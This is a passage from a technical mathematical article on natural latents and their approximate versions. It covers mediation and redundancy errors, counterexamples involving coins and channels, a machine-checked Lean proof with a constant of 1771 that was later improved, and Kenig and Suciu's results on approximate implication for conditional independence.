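First, mediation errors add up. With n observations, the mediation error is a sum of n − 1 terms, one for each observation after the first. If each observation shares 0.01 bits with the earlier ones beyond what Λ explains, the total for 1,000 observations is about 10 bits. If we group the observations into two halves, the error includes only the information shared between the halves beyond what Λ explains, and not the dependence within each half.

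Second, a single flip gives little information about the coin. The variable that records which side the coin favours has 1 bit of entropy. The table shows how uncertain this variable remains after one group of flips, and the resulting bound on its uncertainty given any exact mediator.

| Flips in each group | Uncertainty after seeing one group (bits) | Guarantee from the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|
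| 1 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The guarantee for single flips is useless because it allows an error of at least 1 bit, and the uncertainty about a two-valued variable can never exceed 1 bit. For large groups of flips, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they handled many observations with a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that dropping any one observation loses little information about Λ′. This suits coins and dice, since 999 rolls of a die give almost the same estimate of its bias as 1,000. But the proof adds an error for each observation, so the bound grows with the size of the system. They called this bound "somewhat unimpressive" and recommended splitting the system into two halves.

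Grouping only helps if there is enough evidence to fill the groups. Two single flips of a coin of unknown bias share only 0.08 bits of information. A constant variable is a perfect redund for them, and its mediation error is the same 0.08 bits. The error is small even though the constant explains nothing that the flips have in common, so one has to compare an error in bits with the amount of information there was to explain.

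### What Alice can guarantee

A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator and a redund. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are independent given this shared value. Wentworth and Lorell's standard approximate example is a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature very precisely, and distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

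Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural, and Bob's is a mediator because he wants his model to explain how the observations are related. By the main theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's to within his mediation error plus twice her redundancy error, and she doesn't need to know which variable he uses.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. For Alice's variable to be within δ bits of a function of every possible mediator, it must therefore be within δ bits of a function of X₁ and of a function of X₂. So her redundancy error is at most δ, and when Bob's variable is an exact mediator, the best guarantee she can give is between one and two times that error. Requiring her own variable to be a mediator rules out trivial choices such as a constant, which is a function of everything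 Bob might use but is useless to her.

Two of the objections in Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique still apply. First, information theory ignores how hard something is to compute. A message scrambled with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse still contains all the information in the original, although nobody can read it. Similarly, Bob's variable might determine Alice's without anyone being able to work out the translation. Second, the answer depends on how one divides up the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a point, their positions share information, but the pair's centre and the distance between the particles can share none. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on a division.

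### Two agents who almost agree

They also assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probability to every observation. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell found that a small KL divergence between the two distributions is not enough.

Their counterexample is a channel that takes a million random bits as input, X₁, and produces a million bits of output, X₂.

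1. If the channel works, the output equals the input, and X₁ is an exact natural latent. If the channel is broken, the output is random and unrelated to the input. The observations then have nothing in common, and an empty variable, which always has the same value, is an exact natural latent.
2. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, but gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and gives 2⁻⁵⁰ to its working.
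3. The divergence is about 50 bits in each direction, because what either of them expects to see is about 2⁵⁰ times less probable according to the other.
4. Alice uses X₁ as her latent variable. It is an exact mediator. The output fails to reveal it only if the channel is broken, when a million bits are missing. The redundancy error is therefore about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit.
5. Bob uses the empty variable, which is an exact redund. Its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit, because the input and output share a million bits with probability 2⁻⁵⁰.
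6. Both variables are extremely close to natural for the person using them, but one contains a million bits about the observations and the other contains none.

The gap can be as large as we like. With N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, the errors are about N/2ᵏ bits, the divergence is about k bits, and the gap is N bits. For example, if k is 100 and N is 2⁵⁰, the errors are about 10⁻¹⁵ bits and the gap is about 10¹⁵ bits.

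The example involves both kinds of error. The main theorem covers approximate latent variables when the distributions agree. A lemma from Wentworth and Lorell's later paper covers the reverse case, in which Alice's variable is exactly natural but Bob's distribution Q differs from her distribution P. If P fits a diagram exactly, then Q fits it to within D(Q‖P), because the distribution built from Q's conditional probabilities is the closest to Q of all those that fit the diagram. So Alice's variable is still a mediator under Q, with an error of at most D(Q‖P). It also remains an exact redund if the divergence is finite, since Q then gives no probability to anything P rules out. By the main theorem, Alice's and Bob's variables determine each other to within small errors whenever D(Q‖P) and the errors in Bob's variable are small.

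If Alice and Bob were certain of their views about the channel, the divergence would be a million bits in one direction and infinite in the other, which would correctly indicate that their concepts differ. Their tiny doubts reduce the divergence to 50 bits while adding only a billionth of a bit of error to each latent variable.

### Whether 50 bits is close

Several readers of the post replied that the theory should behave this way. One imagined two competing theories of how to predict brain activity, and a paper with a short but decisive experiment. The paper might contain little information compared with a brain, but researchers who read it would rightly change their concepts, so there is no reason to expect a small update to leave concepts unchanged. The same reader suggested that KL divergence may be the wrong measure, and that two distributions should count as close if they lead to similar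 actions. Another reader compared the change to a phase transition, but wanted such transitions to be rare.

The reply is persuasive for Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether the channel works. But 50 bits is not a large divergence between a person and an AI system. If the system assigns the correct probabilities to text and the person's log loss is 0.1 bits higher per word, the divergence reaches 50 bits after 500 words.

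The problem also remains at small divergences. Suppose Alice's view is unchanged, but Bob now thinks the channel works with probability 99.9%. The divergence is 0.0014 bits in one direction and 0.04 bits in the other. Alice still uses X₁. Bob uses a variable that equals X₁ when the output matches the input and is blank otherwise. His variable is natural to within about 0.01 bits. But under Bob's probabilities, it is blank one time in a thousand, while Alice's still contains a million bits in those cases, so hers contains 1,000 more bits on average. Therefore, no useful bound in bits can depend only on the divergence and the errors in the latent variables.

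However, Bob himself expects the two variables to agree 99.9% of the time. Entropy counts a rare failure in proportion to how much information it loses, so a failure that happens one time in a thousand can account for most of the total. Someone who wants a translation that is usually right could instead measure the probability of disagreement, which is small here. Wentworth and Lorell are reluctant to give up KL divergence because they want to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires bounds on total information.

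They also found a partial remedy. Instead of letting each agent use any natural latent, they fix a recipe, in which the agent redraws each observation at random given all the others and uses the redrawn values as the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell measure the mismatch by how far apart, on average, the two agents' probabilities for the redrawn values are. For n observations,

mismatch ≤ n × D(P‖Q)

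D(P‖Q) is the divergence for all the observations except the ith, plus the average divergence for the ith given the others. Neither part can be negative, so the second is at most D(P‖Q), and there is one such term for each observation. For Alice and Bob's original beliefs about the channel, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits, far less than a million.

This result is approximation-robust, but its conclusion is weaker than the main theorem's. It compares the agents' recipes and doesn't bound the entropy of one agent's variable given the other's. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound mediocre because of the factor of n, which they expect to improve.

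### Latents that survive a change of weights

Alice and Bob have the same two hypotheses about the channel and differ only in how much weight they give each, so one might look for a latent variable that stays natural when the weights change. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* takes up this idea, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car.

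The set-up is a mixture of several distributions over the same observations, with a latent variable defined by the same rule for all of them. If the variable is natural to within ε for every choice of the mixture weights, it is natural to within ε for each distribution separately, because one choice puts all the weight on that distribution. The post calls this version trivial.

The more ambitious version assumes only that the variable is natural to within ε at the current weights, and that small changes in the weights don't change the error to first order. It concludes that a component with weight w has error at most ε/w. This is correct for redundancy, because the uncertainty about the latent variable under a mixture is at least the weighted average of the uncertainties under its components.

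The claim fails for mediation, and the two coins from the first section provide a counterexample. Two fair coins always match under one distribution and always differ under the other. The distributions are mixed equally, and the latent variable is empty. The coins are independent under the mixture, so the mediation error is zero. Since zero is the minimum, small changes in the weights don't affect the error to first order. The claimed bound is therefore zero for each component, but the true error is 1 bit when the coins always match.

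A weaker bound follows from the post's assumptions. When the error is stationary, each component's mediation error is at most ε + log₂(1/w). This gives exactly 1 bit for the coins. The bound doesn't tend to zero with ε, so it isn't approximation-robust. For an approximation-robust guarantee, we have to require that the variable stay natural across the whole range of weights, as in the trivial version.

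In the channel example, this stronger requirement rules out both Alice's and Bob's variables. At equal weights, the output leaves half a million bits of Alice's variable, X₁, uncertain on average, and the input and output share about half a million bits that Bob's empty variable doesn't explain. But the variable that equals X₁ when the output matches the input, and is blank otherwise, passes to within 1 bit at any weights, because the only uncertainty is the yes-or-no question of whether the channel worked. Under Alice's and Bob's original beliefs, its error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, far smaller than the errors of the variables they chose.

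If Alice and Bob both use this variable, they always compute the same value from the same observations, even though Alice expects a million-bit message and Bob expects a blank. Another reader similarly suggested that a realistic agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate latent variable for each, along with a probability for each hypothesis. But the method requires the agents to share a list of hypotheses, and a person and a neural network may not share one.

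## A worked case: proving that a small error stays small

The main theorem about natural latents measures redundancy by the entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), so each observation must nearly determine the latent variable. Many variables one would like to use fail this test badly. A coin's bias is a number with infinitely many digits, and no finite number of flips reveals them all, so its entropy given the flips is infinite. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a variable can always be replaced with a coarser one that passes. Proving this took almost 16 months, during which one published proof turned out to be wrong and the method changed.

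### Two definitions of a natural latent

An earlier definition asks for less. It requires only that, once you have seen one observation, the other tells you nothing more about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets this condition and the mediation condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the entropy conditions a deterministic natural latent. Each kind has three errors:

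| | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) | I(X₁;X₂\|Λ) |
| Redundancy, given X₁ | I(Λ;X₂\|X₁) | H(Λ\|X₁) |
| Redundancy, given X₂ | I(Λ;X₁\|X₂) | H(Λ\|X₂) |

Once you know X₁, you can't learn more about Λ from X₂ than you have left to learn, so the stochastic errors are never larger than the deterministic ones, and they can be much smaller. If you attach an unrelated fair coin flip to Λ, the stochastic errors don't change, but both entropies in the deterministic errors rise by 1 bit.

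That coin flip also shows why the weaker definition isn't enough. If Alice's variable includes private noise, nothing in Bob's model can determine it, so the theorem that any mediator determines any redund fails for stochastic natural latents. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* shows that the entropy conditions make the theory much simpler. Any two deterministic natural latents for the same observations determine each other, up to their errors, and the proof takes a few lines.

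In Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the coin's bias has a mediation error of zero. After one batch, the other adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so each stochastic redundancy error is about 0.5 bits and the total error is about 1 bit. To replace the bias, we can sort the share of heads in the first batch into about 20 bands, with widths chosen so that the sampling error is the same fraction of every band. By a normal approximation, the band has a mediation error of 0.52 bits. The first batch determines the band, and the second leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The total deterministic error is therefore about 1.25 bits, slightly more than the total stochastic error of the bias.

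The conjecture is that there is a constant C such that, for any two observations and any latent variable Λ, some deterministic latent has errors at most C times those of Λ. On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof, suggesting a constant of 2 or 3. They wanted a bound that tends to zero with the errors of Λ and also holds when those errors are large. This is the approximation-robust form from the first section, with f(h) = Ch.

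### Why zero error is easy

Wentworth and Lorell describe the exact case, where all three stochastic errors are zero, as easy. In that case, for any values x₁ and x₂ that can occur together, Λ has the same distribution given x₁, given x₂ or given both.

If we draw a line between x₁ and x₂ whenever they can occur together, the lines divide the values into separate blocks, and every value in a block gives the same probabilities for Λ. Let Γ be the label of the block. Each observation determines Γ, so both entropies are zero.

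It remains to show that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ. They are independent given Λ, and they stay independent if we also condition on the block, because X₁ alone determines it. Within a block, Λ carries no information about the observations, so we can drop it, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ alone.

This construction fails as soon as the errors are positive. Suppose two fair bits match except one time in a million. All four pairs of values can occur, so the lines join everything into a single block. The block label is then constant, and its mediation error is almost 1 bit. A copy of the first bit has a total error of only about 0.00002 bits, but to find it we have to ignore the rare mismatches. A proof of the conjecture needs a rule for what to ignore that works for every distribution, and a bound on the error this adds.

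### The proof of August 2025

On 22 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It proves that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε each, there is a deterministic latent with errors of at most 9ε, 9ε and zero.

A reader of the post suggested an example that helps explain the steps. Suppose the temperature determines whether a mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples, and both change at about the same temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know what the temperature is.

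1. Discard the true temperature and draw a new one at random from its distribution given the state of the mirror. This is called resampling. The new temperature depends on your skin only through the mirror, so one of the redundancy errors is exactly zero.
2. Among the latents for which that error is zero, pick one that is at least as good as the resampled temperature and whose other errors can't both be improved. Wentworth and Lorell used calculus to show that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same state of the mirror, they imply the same probabilities for the observations.
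3. Merge any such values. The merged variable is a function of the mirror, and here it would be roughly "the temperature is one at which mirrors fog".

When Γ is a function of X₂, learning X₂ removes all the uncertainty about Γ that X₁ leaves, so I(Γ;X₂|X₁) equals H(Γ|X₁). This turns the stochastic errors into deterministic ones without increasing them. Any increase in error comes from the resampling, so the resampling has to keep the other errors small.

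Wentworth and Lorell had argued for this in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), and the factor of 9 came from their argument. If the latent variable Λ is blanked out except with probability z, all of its errors shrink by the factor z, so it seems enough to prove the bound for tiny errors. When two distributions are very close, the KL divergence between them is nearly proportional to the square of their Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities. The argument gets from one distribution to another in three steps, each of length at most √ε. By the triangle inequality, the total distance is at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε.

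### How the resampling step failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof hoping to improve the constant. In October 2025 they reported a numerical example in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. Gillen spent a full day looking for a rounding error before he believed the result. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and dismissed them as rounding errors.

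The mistake is in the blanking, which shrinks the KL divergence and the squared Hellinger distance by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged. The approximation holds only when the ratio of an event's probabilities under the two distributions is close to 1, and blanking doesn't change that ratio either. For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the variable is blank except one time in a million, they become 0.0000009 and 0.0000001, and the first is still nine times the second.

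With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood found examples in which the error grows by an unlimited factor. A simple one has two observations, each of which is either "usual" or "rare":

- both are rare with probability s
- X₁ is usual and X₂ is rare with probability s
- both are usual with probability 1 − 2s

Let Λ be a copy of X₁. The only error is that X₂ doesn't quite determine Λ. With probability 2s, X₂ takes a rare value that leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about X₁, so the error is 2s bits.

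Now resample from X₂. When X₂ is rare, the new variable Λ′ is "rare" or "usual" with equal probability. It is therefore sometimes "rare" when X₁ is usual, which happens with probability s/2. Someone who has seen only X₁ gives this a probability of about s/2, while someone who has also seen X₂ gives it ½. The surprise is log₂(1/s) bits larger for the first person, and the new error is roughly (s/2) × log₂(1/s) bits. If s is one in a million, the error has grown about 5 times, and if s is one in a trillion, about 10 times. There is no limit as s shrinks. (The theorem assumed that every combination has positive probability, but replacing the zeros with much smaller probabilities barely changes these figures.)

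This refutes the resampling step but not the conjecture. The original Λ was already a deterministic latent with a total error of 2s.

The trouble comes from a change in what is being averaged. The assumptions average over the original distribution, in which Λ is never rare when X₁ is usual. The conclusion averages over the resampled distribution, which gives that case much more weight. Within days, Wentworth and Lorell proved a version that keeps the original average throughout. Write P for the original distribution, and S and Q for the results of resampling Λ from X₂ and from X₁. Let R be the result of resampling from one and then from the other. Then

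D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S)

In the example, the right-hand side is 2s and the left-hand side is about 1.7s. The inequality holds with constant 1, but the August proof needs a bound on the errors of the resampled variable itself, which the inequality doesn't give. Soon after confirming the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell estimated a more than 80% chance that it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

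### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by measuring errors differently, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P,Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M)

Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a sample is drawn from P or Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that the sample gives about the flip.

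The Jensen-Shannon divergence has two properties that KL divergence lacks. First, the midpoint of P and Q gives every event at least half the probability that either one gives it, so the logarithms in the formula never exceed 1 bit, and a rare event can contribute at most in proportion to its probability. Second, its square root is a true distance, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so we can chain small steps without any blanking trick.

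Suppose Λ has Jensen–Shannon errors ε₁ and ε₂ for the two redundancy conditions and ε_med for mediation, where ε₁ measures how far Λ is from depending on X₁ alone. If we resample Λ from X₁, the first redundancy error becomes zero. To bound the second, we need the distance from Q to R, where R is now the distribution obtained by resampling Λ from X₁ and then from X₂.

1. Q is within √ε₁ of P, and P is within √ε₂ of S, so Q is within √ε₁ + √ε₂ of S.
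2. S and R come from P and Q by averaging over X₁ in the same way. Averaging can't move distributions further apart, so S is within √ε₁ of R.
3. Q is therefore within 2√ε₁ + √ε₂ of R, and the new error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

The same reasoning bounds the new mediation error by (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². Both new errors are at most five times the sum of the original errors. If all three errors start at 0.01, neither new error exceeds 0.09, which is the same factor of 9 that the August argument claimed for KL divergence. In the example with rare events, the error is about 0.62s before resampling and 0.56s afterwards, however small s is.

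This didn't settle the conjecture, because Lorell's theorem covers only resampling and the rest of the August proof relies on KL errors. Lorell was also unsure whether to switch measures. One reader argued that KL divergence ought to be asymmetric, because it measures the extra description length from using a false model to describe the truth, and that wanting a symmetric measure suggests KL is the wrong tool. Another replied that this extra length is what matters for natural latents, since minds should prefer models that keep it low.

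The new measure behaves better, but in exchange it barely reflects how much information a rare failure loses. For the million-bit channel that might be broken, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the message gives a KL divergence of 1,000 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.001 bits, and it could be nearly as large for the same chance of losing a one-bit message.

### Searching for the worst case

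While the proof was broken, the best evidence for the conjecture was numerical. Harwood and Gillen described it in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (8 January 2026). For many distributions, they used an optimiser to find the stochastic latent and the deterministic latent with the smallest total errors, then compared those totals. With two-valued observations, the deterministic total was never more than 1.82 times the stochastic one. With three-valued observations, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79, although the optimiser often got stuck, and this problem worsened as the number of values grew.

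They also noted that three deterministic latents are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has H(X₂|X₁). The smallest of these errors is an upper bound on the best deterministic error. They hoped to prove that the stochastic error is at least some fixed fraction of this bound, which would have proved the conjecture.

A reader showed that this can't work. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so the smallest stochastic error is zero, but I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁) are all k bits. Any proof therefore has to find latents that keep only some of the detail in the observations.

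Harwood and Gillen had an almost complete proof for two fair bits but no promising method for the general case. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

### A proof checked by a machine

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. He had spent about a month trying out ways of using large language models to write it. The theorem covers any two observations with finitely many values. There is a function Γ of the observations such that, for every latent variable Λ,

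total deterministic error of Γ ≤ 1771 × total stochastic error of Λ

Contributors soon reported smaller constants, first 698 and then 96. The constant can't be much below 2, because a reader reported an example with a ratio of at least 1.948. Lorell's earlier experiments had kept producing a ratio of about 1.838, so Harwood and Gillen's search, which stopped at 1.82, had missed worse cases. The reader who reported the 1.948 example also used mainly the AI model GPT-5.6 to produce a Lean proof for any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number.

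Lean's kernel accepted the proof, so the theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody has to trust a language model or a human reader to have checked each step, which matters because an earlier false proof stood for two months.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. A model may add an assumption that makes a theorem easier to prove, and the result will still compile. In this case there is good independent evidence that the statement is the intended one. Another researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement, and a short piece of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version. The reduction to 698 shows why people still have to read the statements. The new bound compiled, but the general theorem in the same files still had the constant 1771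 because nobody had yet connected the two.

The check also doesn't explain the result or show how to build Γ from Λ, and Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose. He would like a proof with a constant near the true value, because he expects one with a loose constant to depend on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

A constant variable always has a total error of I(X₁;X₂), so the theorem adds something only when 96 times the stochastic error is smaller than that. Carol's batches share 3.9 bits and the bias has a stochastic error of 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a total error of at most 96 bits, while a constant variable achieves 3.9. The shared information grows so slowly with the number of flips that each batch would need about 2¹⁹⁴ of them before the guarantee improved on a constant variable. If the true constant is about 2 instead of 96, a theorem with that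 constant would guarantee a total error of at most about 2 bits for the batches Carol already has.

When the errors are small enough, the result does what Wentworth and Lorell wanted. Suppose Alice has a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.001 bits. Then some Γ has a total deterministic error of at most 0.096 bits, and by the main theorem, any exact mediator that Bob uses determines Γ to within 0.096 bits. The guarantee covers Γ, not the variable Alice started with.

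### A stricter version that fails

Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, so Γ can have a larger mediation error than Λ. One reader preferred a version that bounds them separately, with Γ's mediation error no larger than Λ's and its redundancy error at most a constant times Λ's. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample to that version.

Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong with probability 0.1. The error has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so X₁ and X₂ share 0.531 bits. Let V reveal X₁ with probability 0.01 and otherwise be blank. When V is blank, it accounts for none of the shared information, so its mediation error is 99% of 0.531 bits, or about 0.526 bits. When V reveals X₁, it adds 0.469 bits of information about X₁ beyond what X₂ gives. This happens 1% of the time, so V adds about 0.005 bits on average.

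| Latent | Mediation error | Total redundancy error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| A constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| A copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant would be an excellent substitute for V, but its mediation error is 0.0053 bits too large, so the stricter version excludes it.

Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. The four possible pairs of bits form a ring, 00, 01, 11, 10, in which neighbours share one bit. If Γ takes different values on two neighbours, knowing only their shared bit leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Γ. Each bit value occurs half the time, so each such change adds 0.2345 bits to the redundancy error. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so its error is at least 2 × 0.2345 = 0.469 bits.

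The smallest redundancy error of any admissible deterministic latent is therefore 100 times V's. If V reveals the bit one time in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, and it keeps growing as V reveals the bit less often, so no constant factor bounds it for every V.

V succeeds because it is a random mixture of two deterministic latents, equal to a copy of X₁ with probability 1% and to a constant otherwise. Its errors are the corresponding weighted averages of theirs. A deterministic latent can't mix the two in this way. Adding the errors together removes the advantage, since a weighted average of two sums is never smaller than both of them. In the table, the copy of X₁ has a smaller sum than V. A mixture can do better than the average if its value doesn't reveal which latent was used, which is why the constant in Lorell's theorem has to be larger than 1.

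With a little slack, this example no longer refutes the stricter version. If Γ may have up to twice the mediation error of V, the constant is admissible whenever V reveals the bit at most half the time. If V reveals it more often, the copy of X₁ has less than twice the cost of V. If Γ may instead exceed V's mediation error by a fixed number of bits, the cost ratio is also bounded, but the bound grows without limit as that number shrinks. Neither observation proves that a relaxed version holds for every distribution.

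### Five robust versions of one exact fact

| Claim | Errors measured by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling Λ keeps its redundancy errors small | KL divergence | False, by an unlimited factor |
| Resampling from both observations in turn stays close to the original distribution | KL divergence | True, with a factor of 1 |
| Resampling Λ keeps its redundancy and mediation errors small | Jensen–Shannon divergence | True, with a factor of 5 |
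| Some deterministic latent has a small sum of errors | KL divergence | True, with a factor between 1.95 and 96 |
| Some deterministic latent has no more mediation error than Λ, and a small redundancy error | KL divergence | False, by an unlimited factor |

All five claims are true when the errors of Λ are zero, because resampling then changes nothing and the block label meets every condition exactly. The exact theorem therefore does not show which of the robust versions holds.

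The two false claims also need different remedies. Jensen–Shannon divergence repairs the resampling step because it limits how much a rare event can add to the error, but it wouldn't repair the claim about mediation. V's errors are still weighted averages under the new measure, so its redundancy error still goes to zero as it reveals the bit less often, while that of every admissible deterministic latent stays above a fixed level. The mediation claim needs a sum or some slack in place of the strict limit.

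## When an exact theorem has an approximate version

When variables take a fixed, finite number of values, a general argument shows that almost any exact theorem has an approximate version. But the resulting bound may be useless in practice.

### A bound that always exists

Suppose it is an exact theorem that c = 0 whenever h = 0, for every distribution of some variables that each have a fixed finite number of values. Suppose also that h and c change continuously with the probabilities, as entropies and mutual informations do. For each tolerance t, let f(t) be the largest value of c among the distributions with h ≤ t. Then c ≤ f(h) by definition, and f(0) = 0 by the exact theorem. We still have to show that f(t) shrinks to zero as t does.

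If it didn't, there would be some ε > 0 and a sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, … with h(Pₙ) ≤ 1/n and c(Pₙ) ≥ ε. Each distribution is a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges to a distribution P*. By continuity, h(P*) = 0 and c(P*) ≥ ε, which contradicts the exact theorem.

Mathematicians call this a compactness argument. It proves that f exists but gives no formula for it. f may also depend on how many values the variables can take, and the bound it gives can get worse without limit as that number grows. For natural latents, the exact case was easy to prove, so compactness gives an approximate version of Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture for any fixed number of values. The hard part was finding a bound proportional to the error, with a single constant (at first 1771) that works for every number of values.

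### The intersection rule

The argument also requires the set of distributions covered by the theorem to include its own limits. Intersection, a standard rule of probability, doesn't meet this requirement. The rule holds for every strictly positive distribution, meaning one in which every combination of values can occur. If X is independent of Y given Z, and X is independent of Z given Y, then X is independent of the pair (Y, Z). The premises imply that P(x|y,z) equals both P(x|z) and P(x|y). Since every pair (y, z) can occur, P(x|y) = P(x|z) for all y and z, so neither probability depends on y or z.

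Now let Y be a fair bit. Let Z be a copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.01, and let X be a separate copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.001. All eight combinations can occur, although the rarest have a probability of only 0.000005. Since X depends on Z only through Y, I(X;Z|Y) is exactly zero. The other premise has an error of

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) = 0.989 − 0.913 = 0.076 bits

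But X shares 0.989 bits with the pair, almost the most that a single bit can share with anything.

The premise error is small because it is an average. Y and Z disagree only 1% of the time. When they do, someone who knows only Z is almost certain of the wrong value of X, and learning Y corrects this and provides about 6.5 bits. These cases contribute only 0.065 bits to the average.

As the copies become more accurate, with X improving faster than Z, the premise error tends to zero and the conclusion error tends to 1 bit. In the limit, X, Y and Z are identical, so the premises hold exactly and the conclusion is false. The rule doesn't cover this limit because it isn't strictly positive. If we require every combination of values to have probability at least some fixed m > 0, the set of allowed distributions includes its limits again, and compactness provides a bound. That bound becomes arbitrarily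 weak as m approaches zero.

In *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Batya Kenig proves that no constant factor works for this rule, even for strictly positive distributions. This affects a common kind of graph for summarising data, which joins two variables with a line unless they are independent given all the others. By the intersection rule, two groups of variables with no path between them are independent. In the example, I(Y;Z|X) is 0.006 bits, so software that treats anything below 0.08 bits as zero would draw no lines. The graph would then imply that three near-copies of one bit are independent.

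A different exact theorem, the double Markov property, avoids the problem. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012) prove this textbook result in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*. Under the same two premises, there is a variable W that Y and Z each determine, and X is independent of the pair (Y, Z) given W. When every pair (y, z) can occur, W has to be constant, and we recover the intersection rule. But the double Markov property holds for every distribution, so compactness applies to it. In the example, we can take W to be Y. Then W has 0.081 bits of uncertainty given Z, and the other errors are zero. W is the same kind of variable as the block label in the exact theorem about natural latents.

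### Implications that keep errors in proportion

Kenig also proves a positive result about directed diagrams. If a distribution fits a diagram to within ε bits, in the sense that Wentworth and Lorell use, then every conditional independence implied by the diagram under Pearl's d-separation criterion also holds to within ε bits, however large the diagram is.

There is a short proof. Let Q be the product of the probabilities of each variable given its parents. Q fits the diagram exactly, so if the diagram implies that A is independent of B given C, this holds exactly under Q. For any such Q,

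I(A;B|C) ≤ D(P‖Q)

with the left-hand side calculated under P. This is the lemma we used for Alice's and Bob's distributions, applied to the diagram with arrows from C to A and B. Including the remaining variables can only increase the divergence. By the definition of fit, D(P‖Q) is at most ε.

The proof measures how far P is from satisfying all the assumptions at once. Other cases are difficult because we measure each assumption separately, and each may nearly hold even though no nearby distribution satisfies them all. For a directed diagram, the separate errors add up to exactly the distance from P to the nearest distribution that satisfies every assumption. For the intersection rule, the separate errors total 0.076 bits, but the nearest strictly positive distribution that satisfies both premises, which makes X independent of the pair, is 0.989 bits away.

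Kenig also proves a bound for two other kinds of premises. If every premise mentions all n variables, or if none of the premises conditions on anything, the conclusion's error is at most n/2 times the total error of the premises. In *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, Kenig and Dan Suciu prove that every implication that follows from Shannon's inequalities has an approximate version with a factor of at most (2ⁿ)!, which is about 21 trillion for four variables. Shannon's inequalities state that conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative. Some of these implications need a factor of at least 3, and the best general factor is unknown.

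### Errors that outgrow their cause

Some exact implications have approximate versions, but only with bounds that aren't proportional to the error. Kenig and Suciu illustrate this with a fact about matrices that also describes variances. If a quantity has zero variance, its covariance with any other quantity is zero. But if its variance is only close to zero, the covariance can be as large as the square root of the product of the two variances. If one variance is 1 and the other is 0.0001, the covariance can be 0.01, or 100 times the smaller variance. If the smaller variance is 0.000001, the covariance can be 1,000 times that variance.

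Independence can behave in the same way. Suppose that A and B are independent, that C and D are independent given A and also given B, and that B and C are independent given D. It follows that C and D are independent. Kenig and Suciu test this implication on the following distribution, where ε is small:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − ε |
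| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

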